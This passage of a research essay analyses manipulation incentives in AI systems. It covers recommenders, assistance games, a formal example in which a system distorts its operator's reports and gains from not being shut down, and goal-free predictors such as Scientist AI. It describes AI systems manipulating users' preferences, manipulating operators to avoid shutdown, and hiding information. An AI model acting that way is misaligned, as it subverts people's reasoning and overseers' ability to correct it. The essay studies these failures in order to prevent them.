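# Manipulation capability and manipulation incentive in AI systems that model humans

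## Incentive, capability and the people who use a model

Preference manipulation means changing what people want by methods that bypass their judgment. Most concern is about systems that learn from human reactions, such as recommender systems, which choose the next post or video a user sees, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers. Such a system can sometimes get more reward by changing its users than by serving them. Some researchers therefore propose building AI that only predicts and pursues no goals. But accurate predictions about people are useful to anyone who wants to influence them, so it is an open question how much of the problem this would solve.

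Suppose a man reads local news on his phone. A recommender picks his articles, and its training rewards clicks over the following months. He clicks on angry articles more often than dull ones, and the more of the angry ones he reads, the more reliably he clicks. By the end of the year he likes a harsher sort of politics than he used to, though no engineer planned this.

In a variant of this case, a model trained only to give accurate probabilities replaces the recommender. A campaign wants the man to oppose a housing scheme. Its strategist drafts forty messages and asks the model how likely he is to turn against the scheme after reading each one. The model answers accurately. It would have scored just as well in training if the accurate answer had been that every message would fail. The strategist sends the message with the highest probability and repeats the exercise every week. By the end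 of the year, the man's politics have moved as far as they did with the recommender.

Both versions are plausible. Platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait in their own rankings. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take this as some evidence that recommenders can learn manipulative behaviour, though they grant that other forces probably explain part of it. As for the campaign, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, now an old model, to simulate how Americans would respond to the materials of 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85, which equals or beats human forecasters. Those are average effects on national samples, and predicting them is still some way from predicting how one person will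 respond to messages on his phone.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two clearer kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them, while coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate both with the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she points out that summer shoppers come in the evening and bring commissions, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs. Either way, the staff know what is going on and decide for themselves. If she makes that threat without the authority to fire anyone, she deceives them, because she gets her way by giving them a false belief. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception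 as manipulation, but they don't think manipulation requires deception, since people can also manipulate with true statements, for example by mentioning recent plane crashes to a friend they don't want to fly.

A nudge predictably shifts people's behaviour by changing how options are laid out, without forbidding any of them or changing their costs much. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. A nutrition label isn't manipulative by this definition, because it is in plain view and doesn't exploit such a weakness.

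Hiddenness is central to Susser and colleagues' account, which suits digital systems well but excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, open tactics that most people would call manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that a person who sees a guilt trip coming and gives in has been moved by bad reasons, or coerced, but not manipulated, though many philosophers disagree. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each kind of theory has trouble with cases that fit another, and a minority of philosophers think no single definition will cover every case.

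*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. This definition covers both open and hidden tactics. It fits the campaign strategist, who acts deliberately, but it is harder to apply to the recommender, because anyone involved may not have intended its effect on the man. If nobody did, Susser and colleagues, who require intention, would have to conclude that his feed did not manipulate him.

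One way round this is to drop intent from the definition, and another is to allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also covers, treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, namely influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them reasons. If the negligence can be the designer's, this account handles both versions of the case without attributing a mind to software, which makes it the most useful option for AI. Manipulation is then influence that works by bypassing or wearing down a person's capacity to reason, and whether anyone intended it, and who, is a separate question.

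It also matters whether the influence changes a choice, a belief or a preference. Suppose the man votes against the housing scheme. The campaign may have changed only his choice, by sending a reminder on polling day when he would otherwise have stayed at home. It may have changed a belief, by leading him to think, wrongly, that the scheme would raise his taxes. Or it may have made him dislike the idea of new neighbours. Only the last is preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants.

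Preference shaping is the hardest of these to detect and to undo. Facts can correct the mistake about taxes but not a dislike, and if someone asks the man afterwards, he will sincerely report that he is happy with his vote. Carroll and colleagues suggest also asking people beforehand what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and then asking after the change whether they approve of it. They may approve, since a person may well want a recommender to get them interested in mathematics. Preferences are much harder for researchers to measure than choices and beliefs, and a different answer on a questionnaire ten minutes after a chat does not establish that a preference has changed.

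### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues arrange the possible definitions of AI manipulation along four axes, the first of which is incentive. A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training or lowers its loss (the penalty for error). It therefore has a manipulation incentive when changing a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour would improve its score. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, and whose arrows show which nodes affect which others. If a path runs from a decision through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. For example, the articles a recommender shows a user today change the user's tastes, and those tastes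 affect what the user clicks next month.

If training counted only the user's click on the current article, that path would disappear from the diagram. An incentive to show him clickbait would remain. Some long-run pressure might also remain, because companies keep retraining and retuning their recommenders to increase profits.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people will not necessarily do so. The incentive means that manipulation would increase its reward, but training still has to find that strategy. The recommender may have too little data to connect this month's articles with next year's clicks, or too little capacity to represent the connection. Its training may also settle early on a decent strategy, such as recommending football news, and never find the one that involves politics. A system can also be capable of manipulation without having an incentive for it. Language models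 learn from novels and internet text full of manipulative characters, and they can reproduce the behaviour although their reward never depended on influencing anyone.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" for systems that reliably act on incentives to manipulate. A system has intent when its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about some objective. This is a claim about behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. There is no agreed test for intent, but one candidate is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

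Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking people whether they noticed an influence prompts some of them to say yes. Harm is even harder to measure because it requires a comparison. Anyone who claims that a feed harmed someone has to say what that person would have become without it, and "without it" could mean random articles, articles in date order, a rival's app or no app. These baselines can lead to different conclusions, and no measurement can show which baseline is right. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by separating process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning at all, from outcome harm, a result that goes against the person's own interests.

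For the invented case the axes come out like this:

| Axis | Recommender trained on clicks | Accurate model used by a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | In the recommender | In the campaign, not in the model |
| Intent | Uncertain; depends on whether the recommender plans | The strategist's |
| Covertness | High, if the man does not know why he sees these articles | High, if he does not know why he got this message |
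| Harm | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |

From where the man sits, little has changed. Incentive and intent have passed from the software to the people using it.

Carroll and colleagues focus on systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, and leave the deliberate use of AI by designers and operators to other research. That division is reasonable, but it leaves out a separate axis for capability, which the campaign case depends on. Manipulation capability is the power to change people in a chosen direction, whether or not the system has any reason to use it. A model can acquire most of what this requires without any incentive to manipulate. Learning to predict people includes learning how they react to what they read, and a model that can estimate the probability of each reaction to each message has the information a persuader lacks. Someone still has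 to choose a message and send it, but that is easy compared with knowing in advance what will work, which has been the hard part of persuasion.

An incentive to manipulate people requires some capability to influence them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has little to gain from trying to change people if its outputs barely affect them.

Propensity is how often a system actually uses manipulative techniques under given conditions, and the conditions are part of the definition. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models in six environments and found that a model's rank in one environment barely predicted its rank in another (the average correlation was 0.055). Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. The campaign's model would score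 zero on most tests of propensity because it writes no messages, but it would be no less useful to the campaign.

### Predictors, planners and operators

Influencing someone can be split into three jobs. A predictor gives probabilities. A planner, which may be a program, an AI agent or a person, compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. An operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and decides its purpose. In the news app, one program both predicts and plans, and the operator is the company that chose clicks as the reward. In the campaign example, the model is the predictor, the strategist is the planner and the campaign is the operator. Without changing the model, the campaign could replace its strategist with a few lines of code that run ten thousand drafts through the model and keep the one with the best predicted result.

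The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a related distinction between malicious people who use AI to manipulate and "loss of control" scenarios, in which manipulation helps AI systems escape oversight. In terms of roles, the difference is whether a person or an AI system does the planning.

One design for safer AI is the objective-uncertain agent, which acts for a person while still learning what that person wants. In the formal version, the assistance game, the human and the agent work for the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Because the agent might be wrong about the goal, it has reason to ask, wait and accept correction. The design's weakness is that the agent can also change the preferences it is learning about. An assistant that books holidays, for example, has an easier task if its user comes to enjoy whatever is simple to book. In *Intent-aligned AI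 systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raise this objection to any system built to do what people intend. They argue that safety research tends to treat human intentions as if nothing outside the person caused them, when a capable system trying to satisfy those intentions will drift towards changing them, even if it does not seek power.

The goal-free predictor has no planner inside it. Its developers train it only to give accurate probabilities, and its training does not depend on the effects of its answers. The leading example is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced as a system whose only "actions" are computing probabilistic answers. Such a model can still forecast what people will do, including what they will do after reading its forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson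 and colleagues, 2026) argues that these forecasts are predictions about the world, not choices made to change it. The paper acknowledges that its safety argument does not cover people who put an honest predictor to harmful use, or agents that others build on top of one. The campaign case is therefore outside the argument's scope and is not a counterexample to it.

### What removing goals might achieve

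An optimist would argue that removing an AI system's goals removes the risk of manipulation. On this view, AI manipulation is new because the system's reward depends on what happens in people's minds, and training searches for whatever increases that reward. Without that search, people who use the model would only be doing what campaigns and advertisers have always done, with better information.

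The opposite answer is that the risk moves to the planner, who has the incentive and gets the capability from the predictor. The man gets the same messages either way. He may even be worse off, since a strategist with a clear aim can be more thorough than a recommender that came to provoke anger by accident.

A possibility between these two views is that removing a model's goals would reduce the risk of manipulation and shift the remaining risk to the people who use the model. Manipulation that nobody intended would stop. People could still use the model to manipulate others deliberately, but a regulator or court could find those responsible, and the developer of a predictive model could refuse some of their questions.

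Different evidence would count against each of these answers. The optimist is wrong if people planning with a goal-free predictor can steer others about as well as systems trained to do so. The claim that the risk merely moves looks weak if much of the manipulation that occurs has no human planner behind it.

None of the available evidence answers the whole question. Formal analysis can prove that an incentive exists, or cannot exist, under stated assumptions, but it cannot prove that real training meets those assumptions. Training experiments reward a system for influence and record what it learns, so they show whether incentives turn into behaviour. However, they often rely on simulated people, and researchers do not understand preference change well enough to simulate it with confidence. Laboratory experiments with real participants can establish cause and effect, but usually only for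 small tasks over short periods. Benchmarks measure how well models predict people, and persuasion trials measure how much messages influence them. Both provide evidence about capability but very little about incentive. Records from deployed systems offer the realism that the other methods lack, but the companies control access to them and have little reason to publish a finding of manipulation. Even a willing company would struggle to distinguish its system's effects on users from changes that would have happened anyway.

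## Formal models of agents that learn human preferences and can change them

Formal work on manipulation incentives starts with the causal influence diagram, which has decision nodes for the system's choices, chance nodes for facts about the world, such as a reader's opinions, and utility nodes for the quantity the system maximises. An arrow from a chance node into a decision node means that the system observes that fact before choosing. A full model also needs formulas and probabilities, but the arrows alone are enough to answer many questions about incentives.

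### The test for a control incentive

A system has a reason to control something if doing so would help it achieve its objective and its decisions can affect that thing. A chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if no move can cause the resignation, that benefit doesn't affect how the program plays. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) based a definition on these two conditions, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) introduced the name "instrumental control incentive".

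A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the utility it expects from its best decision would change if that variable took the value it would have had under some different decision. The decision itself stays the same in this comparison. The expected utility must differ under every optimal policy, in some situation that can really arise.

Take the man with the news app again, with invented figures. A calm feed gets 50 clicks per hundred articles. An angry feed gets 40 from the man as he is now and 70 once it has soured him, and over a long enough period the 70 is what matters. The angry feed is therefore optimal. Now keep the angry articles but hold his opinions where the calm feed would have left them, and the figure drops to 40. The recommender earns those 30 extra clicks by changing him. (The definition is wider than ordinary usage, because it also covers a reason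 to keep someone's opinions exactly where they are.)

The graphical test needs no arithmetic. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. A missing path proves that the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are, while a path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce it, and the true numbers may not.

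In the content recommender's diagram, the path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks. No path leads from the posts to the user's original opinions, because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them.

Anything people read may influence them, so designers can't do much about the arrow from posts to opinions, but they can remove the arrow from the later opinions to the reward. In the redesign that Carey and colleagues describe, the system earns reward for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for real clicks. The angry feed then scores 40 and the calm one 50, so the recommender gains no reward by making the man bitter.

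The click predictor is the weak point. If engineers train it on people who have already spent a year with the angry feed, it will predict about 70, and the incentive to change the man's opinions will return. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who each saw only one post, or assuming that posts have independent effects. They also warn about proxies, which are variables correlated with the one the designers have protected. If the system were rewarded for the number of angry comments the man writes, it could choose the same feed without any incentive to change his opinions.

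### Assistance games

The recommender's reward is clicks, which are at best a rough sign of what its users want. In an assistance game, the target is the human's preferences. The human and the assistant share a reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_A and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences and that only the human knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.

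In assistance games, much good behaviour emerges without anyone programming it separately. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best way to play is for the human to teach and the assistant to learn. In simple versions of the game, the best way to play also includes the assistant accepting correction.

That last result is fragile. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the assistant's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The command is useful to the assistant only as information, and a wrong model can make the command look uninformative. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by relaxing the assumptions that the game happens only once, that the human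 is rational and that giving feedback is no burden to the human.

The user's preferences, θ, do not change during the game. No arrow runs from the assistant's actions to θ, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on it. An assistant that books holidays can't raise its score by giving its user a taste for package tours, because the score depends on the θ the user started with.

The assistant does, however, have an incentive to influence the user's reports, because its first action affects what the user reports, which in turn affects its next action and its reward. This incentive is usually harmless and even welcome, since a well-chosen question gets a more useful answer. But it can also give the assistant a reason to distort the reports.

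### A manipulation that shifts the report by one

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a small example (Example 26) in which an operator is equally likely to want the system to shut down (preference 0), do task 1 (preference 1) or do task 2 (preference 2). The system first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then receives a report of the operator's preference, then picks 0, 1 or 2. The operator reports truthfully unless manipulated. Manipulation changes a report of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 0.

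The system and the operator get the same payoff, which is 0 if the system shuts down, 1 if it does the right task and −1 if it does the wrong one. If the system has manipulated the operator, any task it does adds b to that payoff.

An honest system does as the operator says. A third of the time it shuts down and earns 0, and otherwise it does the right task and earns 1, so its expected utility is 2/3. A system that manipulates the operator and then subtracts one from the report also always recovers the true preference, so its expected utility is 2/3 × (1 + b). If the system is certain how the operator will react, manipulating is optimal for any positive b, because the system can reverse the distortion and loses no information.

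Now suppose that the same manipulation moves a different operator's report by two places. Subtracting one then gives the wrong answer every time.

| Policy | Report moves by one | Report moves by two |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the operator alone and do as told | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulate, then subtract one | 2/3 × (1 + b) | 2/3 × (b − 1) |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 |

Carey and Everitt give a wrong guess a payoff of −2/3, which corresponds to a b close to zero. However, the payoff formula printed with their example sets b to 1, which would make the two manipulation payoffs 4/3 and 0. When b is small, manipulating beats honesty only if the probability of the first kind of operator exceeds 1 − b/2, or 95% for a b of 0.1. The honest policy earns 2/3 from either operator, so the system doesn't need to know which one it faces.

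The system scrambles the one signal that could correct it because it believes it can unscramble that signal. It is not working against the operator's interests, since the operator shares in b, and the operator's preference never changes.

In another of Carey and Everitt's cases, a chatbot serves the wants it has inferred, but its user has no control over it. The chatbot manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It still shuts down whenever the user would truly want it to. But if the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the policy's expected utility would fall to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

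### Assistants that withhold information

Emmons and colleagues prove that, in games where neither the human nor the assistant sees everything, even an assistant with exactly the human's goals sometimes has to take "observation-interfering" actions. An action is observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information.

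One reason an assistant may interfere with what a human observes is that it knows something it cannot say directly. Suppose a holiday assistant learns that a hotel is about to close, but can only choose which reviews to display. If its user understands a blank page to mean "stay away", hiding the reviews withholds some information but conveys a more important warning. This can be optimal even when the human plays perfectly, which seems to contradict a classic theorem that extra information never hurts a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by showing that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if separate actions do.

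The assistant may also hide information to learn the user's preferences. If the user picks whatever looks best at the moment, hiding the prices could reveal how much the user cares about being near the sea. The assistant loses this reason to hide information if the user plays optimally or can tell the assistant what they want, which is a good argument for letting people state their preferences.

Human error can be another reason for an assistant to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues model a person who usually picks the better option but makes mistakes, and in some cases makes more of them with complete information. In those cases, the assistant can do better by leaving some information out. An online shop does something similar when it shows four kettles instead of four hundred.

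Emmons and colleagues call all of this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Few people who use an assistant know its policy, so the distinction offers limited reassurance in practice. The result also makes such systems harder to audit, because an assistant that withholds information may have bad goals, or it may have good goals but a poor way to communicate with its user.

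### When preferences can change

People's preferences change, partly because of the systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, to include this. A Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state.

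If the agent can change a person's preferences, the diagram needs an arrow from the agent's decision to the person's later preferences. Whether the agent has an incentive to change those preferences depends on whether the later ones count towards its reward. The designer decides this, often without noticing.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate the exposure now and scores it at −100. If the exposure turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would score further exposure at +100. If the system then left him alone, he would return to his old self.

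One candidate objective is real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Exposing him gives a reward of −100 once and 100 at each later step, so the total over ten steps is 800. For any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy exposes him. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement use something close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences when he clicks.

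Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This gives the system at least as strong a reason to convert Bob, because by then he would approve even of the first exposure. Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns in training that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging her does, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

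One possible fix is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. One common way of training assistants, in which developers learn a reward model once and then optimise it, may amount to the same thing. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot built on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

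Designers can also shorten the system's planning horizon. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, because the second step only makes up for the loss in the first. Carroll and colleagues consider this method useful but imperfect, since a short horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

They compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight are flawed. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so restrictive that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

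A better formula alone would not resolve the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, and the mathematics does not show which of his preferences are corrupted. The same numbers would describe good parenting if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgment about which changes are legitimate, and that judgment has to come from outside the model.

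I think the formal work is still useful, because it shows where the moral question enters and that "give people what they want" doesn't answer it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Removing the incentive

If nobody can say which preferences a system should leave people with, it may be enough to stop rewarding the system for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They mark part of the world as delicate, meaning the agent must have no incentive to control it. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

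The comparison that detects a control incentive becomes the training objective. In the news app, the designers would mark the man's preferences as delicate and score the angry feed by how often he would click on it if a default feed had shaped his opinions. If the default is the calm feed, the angry one scores 40 and loses. The designers need a model of how his preferences would have developed under the default, but they don't have to specify which preferences he should have, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls an unenviable task.

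The agent may still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender whose suggestions shift its users' tastes. The method reduced the overall shift compared with no intervention, but it also made the recommendations more accurate, which eventually caused more drift. They conclude that removing the control incentive is not enough to ensure safety.

Carey and Everitt give a harsher example involving causal indifference, a path-specific objective for shutdown. Under this objective, the system plans as if it could not affect whether its operator tells it to stop. Manipulating the operator earns some reward directly, so the system does it anyway. As a result, the operator sometimes doesn't ask for a shutdown when one is needed. The system obeys its instructions, but the operator would have been better off if it had shut down.

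These are side effects, which Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes from influence that helps an agent reach its goal. A penalty on preference shift covers both. The designers estimate how far a person's preferences have moved from some baseline and subtract a proportional amount from the system's reward. In the news app, the angry feed's advantage is 20 clicks per hundred, so any penalty above 20 for souring the man makes the calm feed optimal, while a penalty of 10 leaves the angry feed optimal. The penalty applies whether or not changing him helps the system reach its goal, which is its main advantage over a path-specific objective. Its drawback is that it treats all change alike, so the system would be penalized just as much for getting a man interested in mathematics.

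Another approach protects the human's ability to switch the system off, without directly addressing preferences. Carey and Everitt prove that a system can't leave its user worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline if it meets three conditions: it shuts down when told to, it ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would do more harm than stopping, and it can always be stopped without loss. The guarantee still permits some preference shaping. In their example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since the human would still be right not to switch it off. Checking two of the conditions also requires knowing the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that would have little need for the human's instructions.

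### Influence that nobody can avoid

All of these remedies treat a person's existing preferences as something to protect, at least by default. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that preferences do not simply exist before a system affects them. People form them partly by acting, using tools and dealing with others. Measuring preferences also helps shape them. For example, patients judge a treatment differently when doctors describe it by its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the odds are identical. On this view, an assistant influences its user's answer by asking the question.

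Kanwal and Tran add that people want some of their preferences shaped. For example, schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. They propose judging an AI system by how it changes people's preferences over time. These changes should be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation. They should also leave people more capable, and people should endorse them on reflection.

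The objection is strong against penalties on preference shift, which need a baseline. If every possible feed shapes a user's preferences, there are no uninfluenced preferences to use as that baseline, only a choice between influences. The objection is weaker against path-specific objectives, which let a system influence people but don't reward it for doing so. That rule is sensible even if every feed influences people. Path-specific objectives still need a default, though, and Kanwal and Tran would be right to ask who chose it.

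Their own criteria have the same problem. Alice eventually endorsed her unhealthy diet, and a skilful enough system could probably secure endorsement "on reflection" as well. The requirement that beliefs be accurate is more useful because outsiders can check it. It would exclude Bob's conspiracy theories but allow the piano lessons.

### From the diagram to a trained system

Every result above describes an optimal agent in a world whose structure the researcher has specified. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and only for systems "smart enough" to do what serves their goals. Because the analysis ignores how a system works inside, its results are general, but they can't show whether a particular network has found the manipulative strategy.

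A diagram of a language model's reward also would not reveal manipulative habits the model picked up from its training text. Bob's values of −100 and +100 are assumptions, and the ambiguity in his case depends on them. To find the real values, a researcher would have to measure how much a person likes something before and after a system changes his preferences.

I would worry most about causal paths that a diagram of training leaves out. Suppose a company adopts the safer recommender, which earns reward only for clicks predicted from users' original opinions. The diagram of its training contains no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward, and the theorem holds. The company then trains twenty versions with slightly different settings, runs each for three months and keeps the one with the highest advertising revenue. That revenue depends on users' opinions after the posts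 have changed them, so the posts can now affect which version is kept by changing opinions. A diagram of any single training run would omit this path. Consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what a model's answers would cause once released, would also have to exclude this kind of selection.

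## What theory guarantees about a predictor without goals

One design does exclude that kind of selection. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is building Scientist AI around a goal-free predictor called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

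Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor's answers approach those of an honest ideal, and that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that departs from this ideal in an organised and harmful way.

### The honest ideal

The ideal is the Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, which gives each theory a probability, and adjusts those probabilities by how well each theory explains the evidence. The adjusted probabilities are the posterior. Suppose that under one theory, a letter about parking turns 30% of its readers against a housing scheme, and under a rival theory, it turns 10% against. The prior gives each theory a probability of 50%. One reader then turns against the scheme, which is three times as likely under the 30% theory. The odds become three to one in that theory's favour, and the forecast for the next reader rises from 20% to 25%.

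The Predictor's theories are causal models of the world, and its evidence is a fixed dataset. The posterior probability of a statement y, given context x, is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset of n observations. Training reduces a loss, J, that equals zero only when the Predictor, Q, gives the posterior probability for every question. Each question therefore has exactly one best answer, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

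Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, meaning calibrated and non-strategic. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. It can also leave a question open, because the Predictor averages theories that fit the evidence equally well. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that the Predictor has no drive to intervene in the world to settle which theory is right. By contrast, a recommender rewarded for guessing its users' next click could gain by making their tastes simpler.

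### Claims and facts

Most text records what people chose to say, which may be false or self-serving. A step before training, called contextualisation, therefore records only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. If a campaign leaflet claims that the housing scheme will raise taxes, the record reads "the campaign's leaflet stated in May that the scheme will raise taxes", which is true whether or not taxes rise.

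The Predictor treats whether taxes will rise as a latent variable, an unobserved fact whose probability it has to estimate. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes reasons why the source might have made the claim, which must always include that the claim is true. When users then ask a question in the syntax reserved for facts, they get an estimate of whether taxes will rise rather than of what a person would write about taxes.

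The Predictor is trained to explain the manipulative letters in contextualised data, and this training gives it no reason to produce similar ones, whereas an ordinary language model might. It also starts as a random network, because an existing language model would bring habits it had learned by imitation. But the Predictor still learns from a manipulative letter which lies work, even if its own answers are honest. For example, it can give a low probability to taxes rising and a high probability to the letter's readers believing that they will.

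Bengio and colleagues say what contextualisation has to achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that factual syntax will keep its ordinary meaning in areas such as human motives, where nearly every record is a claim. During the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, and Bengio answered that these meanings might drift.

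### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result at the World Cup. The player could be right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. Training that scored forecasts against events they had influenced would reward the same strategy.

Consequence-invariant training removes the signal that would reward manipulation. The loss, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep may depend only on the fixed data. None of them may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers had or are expected to have. Expected effects are excluded because, as Bengio explains, a system that models the world could work out that a biased answer now would reduce its prediction errors later.

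This rule would stop the company with twenty recommenders from keeping the one that earned the most. It also applies to later generations. The developer may add observations made after release to the next training dataset as ordinary records, but may not let the results of deployment influence which future Predictors it selects. A business would find that hard to obey. If customers leave because the forecasts disappoint them, and the company builds a successor that sells better, the consequences of the forecasts have influenced training.

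### Forecasting the effects of an answer

The Predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, partly because a guardrail needs those forecasts to decide which answers to withhold. It treats a released answer as an event set from outside, and estimates Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)), the probability of y given x if the system releases the number q. The "do", a notation from the mathematics of causation, marks an intervention.

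If a good forecaster gives a team a 90% chance of winning, that is evidence that the team is strong. If someone intervenes and sets the published number to 90%, that number is not evidence about the team, although it may still make the players more confident. Intervening on the Predictor's answer can therefore change its estimates about the future but not about the past.

Suppose a newspaper plans to print the Predictor's forecast that voters will reject the housing scheme. For each number the paper might print, the posterior contains one correct estimate of the vote, and training penalises the Predictor for missing it. Training does not reward the Predictor for any particular result, and no learning signal passes back through the printed number. The Predictor can therefore learn that a forecast of 80% would discourage the scheme's supporters without gaining any reason to issue that forecast.

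These estimates concern futures that have not happened, so training cannot check them against results. Bengio and colleagues instead require that the same causal mechanisms explain both past and future events. They suggest splitting the loss into one part for explaining the dataset and another for extending those explanations into forecasts, and preventing the forecasting part from altering the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such what-if questions accurately as an open problem.

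### Forecasts that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the outcome it predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of AI forecasts that influence an election, and proposes that the AI make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that such a forecast describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows that the premise is false.

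The later version of Scientist AI asks for forecasts that take their own release into account. Bengio and colleagues require a released number q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

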